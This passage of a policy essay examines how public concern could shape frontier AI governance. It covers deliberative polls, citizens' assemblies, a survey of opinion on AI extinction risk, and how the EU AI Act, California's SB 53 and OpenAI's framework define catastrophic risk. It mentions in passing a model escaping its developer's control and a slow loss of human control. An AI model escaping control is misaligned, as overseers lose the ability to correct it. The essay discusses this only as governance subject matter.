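The Research Council distinguished between getting the science right and getting the right science, which means studying the questions that concern people. An excellent study of how often a chatbot helps people make explosives would not address the concerns of citizens who fear a loss of control. The council did not expect deliberation to end in agreement, and the agency kept its legal power to decide. Deliberation can therefore show a government where citizens and specialists differ, but the government still has to choose between them.

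### Values inside the numbers

Critics of the compromise object that specialists cannot produce a probability without making value judgments. Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson gave an example in 1982. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became safer as measured by accidental deaths per million tons of coal, but more dangerous as measured by deaths per thousand miners. Both figures were correct, because machines let each miner dig far more coal. The choice between them depends on whether one wants to produce coal with the fewest deaths or to know how dangerous a miner's job is.

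Specialists who assess frontier AI also have to choose which harms to count. Counting only deaths in a single disaster leaves out a slow loss of human control in which nobody dies, but if they count every harm from AI, they may overlook an extinction risk among much more frequent frauds and accidents.

For AI, the probability of catastrophe also depends on what governments do. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules, so their estimates were partly predictions of how governments would respond. A government that relaxed its rules because the estimate was low could remove the protection those experts had assumed. Officials would do better to ask for a separate estimate for each policy, including doing nothing.

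A defender of the compromise can answer that the line between facts and values need not be sharp to be useful. Specialists could publish several versions of each figure and let citizens say which harms matter to them. This works for coal mines, where anyone can understand both ways of counting. This approach is harder to use when the choice is deep in a technical model, because citizens may not know that anyone made it. They would need specialists from opposing camps to point it out.

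### What discussion does to opinion

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to measure what people would think if they were better informed. Researchers survey a random sample, bring the participants together to read balanced material, talk in moderated groups and question competing experts, then survey them again. Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies held such polls among their customers. On average, the share willing to pay more for renewable power rose from 52 to 84 percent.

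South Korea used a similar method in 2017, after its new president, Moon Jae-in, had promised to cancel two partly built nuclear reactors. A government commission surveyed about 20,000 people and selected 500 of those willing to take part. The 471 who completed the process studied the subject for a month and met for three days. In the first survey, about 37 percent wanted to finish the reactors, 28 percent wanted to scrap them and 36 percent were undecided. By the end, 59.5 percent wanted to finish them and 40.5 percent to scrap them. Yet 53 percent wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run.

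Polling people only on whether they feared nuclear power would not have revealed this combination of views. The government acted on both views by finishing the reactors and keeping its plan to build no more.

It is less clear whether either group corrected a mistake. The Texans may have learned that renewable power was cheaper than they thought, or discovered that they cared more about clean air than they had realized, and the change of opinion would look the same in both cases. Researchers can get some evidence by testing what people know before and after deliberation, but a person can learn the facts and still change her mind because one side had the better speaker.

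Discussion can also make people more extreme. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie had 63 people in Colorado discuss climate change and two other issues, in separate groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. After talking, members of each group agreed with one another more, and the liberal and conservative groups moved further apart. The groups had no moderator or balanced briefing, and their members mostly started on the same side. Deliberative polls mix people with different views partly to avoid this. But if most people in a country worry about AI, a random group will start out worried too, and discussion may make it more so.

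### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Several countries have asked randomly chosen citizens about AI, but mostly about its everyday uses. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, it brought 60 people together for three weekends to say what they wanted from European AI policy. In 2025, the 40 participants in a Swiss assembly made 20 proposals after four days, including one for a federal AI office. According to the technical university EPFL, 81 percent named malicious uses of AI as a main concern and 77 percent named deepfakes. Ten percent trusted technology companies, and 42 percent trusted the Swiss authorities.

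In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents considered how their local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they met over three weekends and spent more than 1,000 hours in total, about 25 each. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong agreement. This is good evidence that ordinary people can reach detailed conclusions about AI. But it is little evidence that they could do the same for extinction risk, which raises questions a county doesn't have to answer when it decides how to use AI.

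A panel of 40 is also small. If 55 percent of a county supported a proposal, a random panel of 40 would still contain a majority of opponents about one time in five. For a panel of 1,000, the chance would be less than one in a thousand. Organizers can balance a small panel by age, sex and education, but they cannot easily balance it by opinions they don't know or by willingness to spend three weekends discussing AI.

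*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured opinions about catastrophe directly. Before and after a Harvard event in March 2026, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, gave a 13-minute talk. He then spoke for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and took questions for another 13 minutes.

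About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, while the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. People who knew little about the subject moved the most:

| Earlier knowledge of the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
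|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The audience was far from typical. Its median estimate before the talk was 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent that AI researchers gave to a very similar question in 2023, and 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who found the talk unconvincing may also have been less likely to fill in the second survey.

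Kestin and Soares interpret the results as a sign that people updated their beliefs, because those who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. But a persuasive speaker also makes people more confident, whether or not he is right. The newcomers' confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour. A critic of public fear would worry more about this than about the rise in their estimates, since an hour is too short to learn why specialists disagree by a factor of more than 100. A skeptical main speaker might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates.

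A longer assembly could test for probability neglect. Organizers could give half the tables the 20 percent estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's worried group and the other half the skeptics' 0.12 percent, then ask each table how long it would delay a useful model for safety. If the answers were about the same, the probability was not affecting people's choices. Organizers could then share both estimates with everyone before the final vote, so that the test would not mislead anyone.

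### Who decides now

Developers now make most of the judgments about acceptable risk that an assembly might make. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, but it does not specify how to combine them, so multiplying them is only one option. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale damage to health, safety, rights or society. Companies that follow the code of practice, which the Commission published in 2025 to help them comply, set their own criteria for when such a risk is acceptable and justify these to regulators.

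California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk more exactly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose such a risk, but they choose those thresholds themselves. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set a much higher bar for "severe harm" than California sets for catastrophic risk.

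| Rule | Harm it covers | Who judges how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Large-scale damage to health, safety, rights or society | The developer, subject to questions from regulators |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The developer, which must publish its approach |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | OpenAI |

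Each definition makes a value judgment that looks technical. Because SB 53 counts single incidents, a model that caused 10,000 separate accidents with one death each would pose no catastrophic risk under the law. The law also puts a disaster that killed 51 people in the same category as one that killed everyone. Legislators may have had good reasons for these choices, such as wanting a rule that courts could apply, but technical expertise gives no one special authority to make them.

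None of the three sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission came closer in 1986, when it adopted the goal that nuclear accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' combined risk of sudden death from all other accidents. Engineers could then estimate whether a reactor met the goal. Nobody can yet do the same for frontier AI with much confidence, but the public could still help decide what the goal should be.

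### An assembly to set the pace

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose that an assembly of the world's citizens decide how fast frontier AI should advance. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. It would presumably have to judge how much danger is worth accepting for faster progress, a judgment the companies now make for themselves.

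The argument relies on game theory. On this account, companies and countries keep racing because each fears that the others will not slow down. Their situation is like Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If one hunter doubts that the others will stay, he leaves to catch a hare, although everyone would rather share the stag.

A company might value a shared slowdown at 10, racing at 6 and slowing down alone at 0. It should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to do the same. If both companies put the chance at 50 percent, both will race, even though both would prefer a shared slowdown. Trustworthy reports that each was keeping its word could raise both estimates to 70 percent and lead both companies to slow down.

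Landemore and Tang conclude that slowing down requires verification and a witness every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would help with verification. But rivals have little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own thresholds, and foreign governments have even less.

The argument fails if a participant would rather win than share a slowdown. If racing while the rival slows down is worth 12, racing is better whatever the rival does, and no witness can change that. Landemore and Tang deny that the race is like this, but some leaders talk as if it were. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". An assembly might still help by showing leaders that their citizens rank the outcomes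 differently, but only where leaders have to listen.

Speed is a difficulty, since developers replace frontier models within months and a good assembly takes about as long. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* (2026) proposes a sensible division of labor. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but badly suited to working out why a model has just misbehaved. Citizens could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and officials could then act quickly within them.

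In August, Landemore had suggested a faster start. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposed first consulting people through the AI products that hundreds of millions already use, then holding online discussions among people, and finally convening a global assembly. Each stage could correct the one before. She admits that AI models might distort what people tell them, and cites a comparison in which the models' values were sometimes more extreme than those of the average respondent in any of 88 countries. AI companies would also be running a consultation on their own governance.

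Secrecy limits what any assembly can know. Members could not safely read a detailed account of how a model might help someone build a weapon, and governments would not let foreign citizens see military uses of AI. Evaluators could inspect AI models and report only whether the models stayed within the assembly's limits. The assembly would then depend on the evaluators' honesty, so it would need some power to choose or dismiss them.

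Organizers may influence the result more than the members do. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that random selection protects a panel against capture. That is true of its membership, but organizers still write the questions, pick the speakers and prepare the briefing. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans who, after three months of training, would choose among "constitutions", sets of principles for AI models to follow. Experts in government and industry would compile the training materials. Members who heard only from those experts would probably end up with much the same worries as the experts. Letting opposing camps write parts of the briefing, as the South Korean commission did, is a better safeguard.

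The voting rule can also decide the outcome. In a Taiwanese online deliberation that Tang describes, 44 groups of ten people put forward only ideas that everyone in the group could live with, so drastic proposals never got through. If 90 percent of people could live with an idea, about 35 percent of such groups would have no objector, so around 15 of the 44 would pass it on. If only half could live with it, fewer than one group in a thousand would. Proposals to pause AI development or to remove all the rules would almost certainly fail this test. The rule is useful for finding compromises, but reporting the result as proof that the public rejects strong measures would be misleading.

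Governments and companies don't have to obey a global assembly. Landemore compares the AI constitution she proposed in August to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke even though no court can enforce it. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter", but then rejected or weakened many of them. A global assembly also could not count on a regulator to enforce its decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* reports almost no progress toward global rules that could hold the main AI developers to account. One way to give an assembly real power is to put it inside a company. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas proposed that citizens from around the world join or replace OpenAI's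 appointed board, though this would bind only OpenAI.

A global assembly of 1,000 people, chosen in proportion to population, would have about 40 American and 170 Chinese members. It would give Kenyans and Peruvians a voice that American law denies them. But the United States would have to accept a speed limit on AI development from a body that was 96 percent foreign, and trust that the Chinese members could speak freely. Most people affected by the result would not have taken part. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes researchers' focus on small, temporary panels for a related reason, and recommends studying the lasting publics that shape what large numbers of people do.

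### A trigger, a limit or an instruction

Governments can give public concern a role without waiting for a global assembly, and the choice of role matters as much as the procedure. The least demanding option is to require a government to investigate and respond when enough people are worried, as Cambridge did when it convened its review board. The government doesn't first have to decide whether the worry is reasonable. If the fear is baseless, the public has paid for a study. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a $10 million inquiry breaks even if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by one in a million.

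An inquiry into frontier AI may not settle anything, however, because specialists have already argued for months without agreeing. Companies could keep releasing models while the next panel met. A trigger for an inquiry therefore needs a deadline and a rule about what happens in the meantime. Cambridge's council had both when it paused the experiments for a fixed period while it waited for advice.

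Policymakers could instead use public concern to set a limit on acceptable risk. Citizens would say which losses they refuse to risk and what they would give up to avoid them, and specialists would judge whether a model stays within the limit. This approach follows the compromise most closely, but its effect depends on who has the burden of proof. Citizens might accept a one in a million chance of catastrophe a year. If nobody can show that the chance is below one in a thousand, requiring developers to prove safety would amount to a ban, while requiring regulators to prove danger would restrict nothing, and the citizens may have wanted neither outcome.

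Participants should therefore be asked about the missing evidence as well as the risk. Any number they give may also be unreliable, because people's estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on a survey's answer format. Questions about trade-offs are probably safer. An assembly could say whether it would wait six months or three years for a new medicine so that developers could test the model that found it, and officials could work out the risk limit its answer implies.

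A government that treats public concern as a direct instruction does what most people ask. In five national polls that Hendrix compared, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Following such a majority fits the argument from consent, because the people who bear the risk get to refuse it. But the government would then act on people's mistakes as readily as on their values. It would also have to guess how much slower people want AI to go, what they would give up, and whether they would still want a slowdown if China did not slow down.

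A referendum can ask a more exact question, and a citizens' assembly can help to write it. In Ireland, after 99 citizens had deliberated on abortion and recommended changing the constitution, the government put the issue to a national vote in 2018, and 66 percent of voters approved. The vote gave people outside the assembly a chance to reject its recommendation. But Irish voters were deciding a moral question on which most of them had firm views, and the law they changed applied only to Ireland. A vote on frontier AI would ask people to judge a danger whose size specialists dispute, and to consent on behalf of people in other countries who could not vote.
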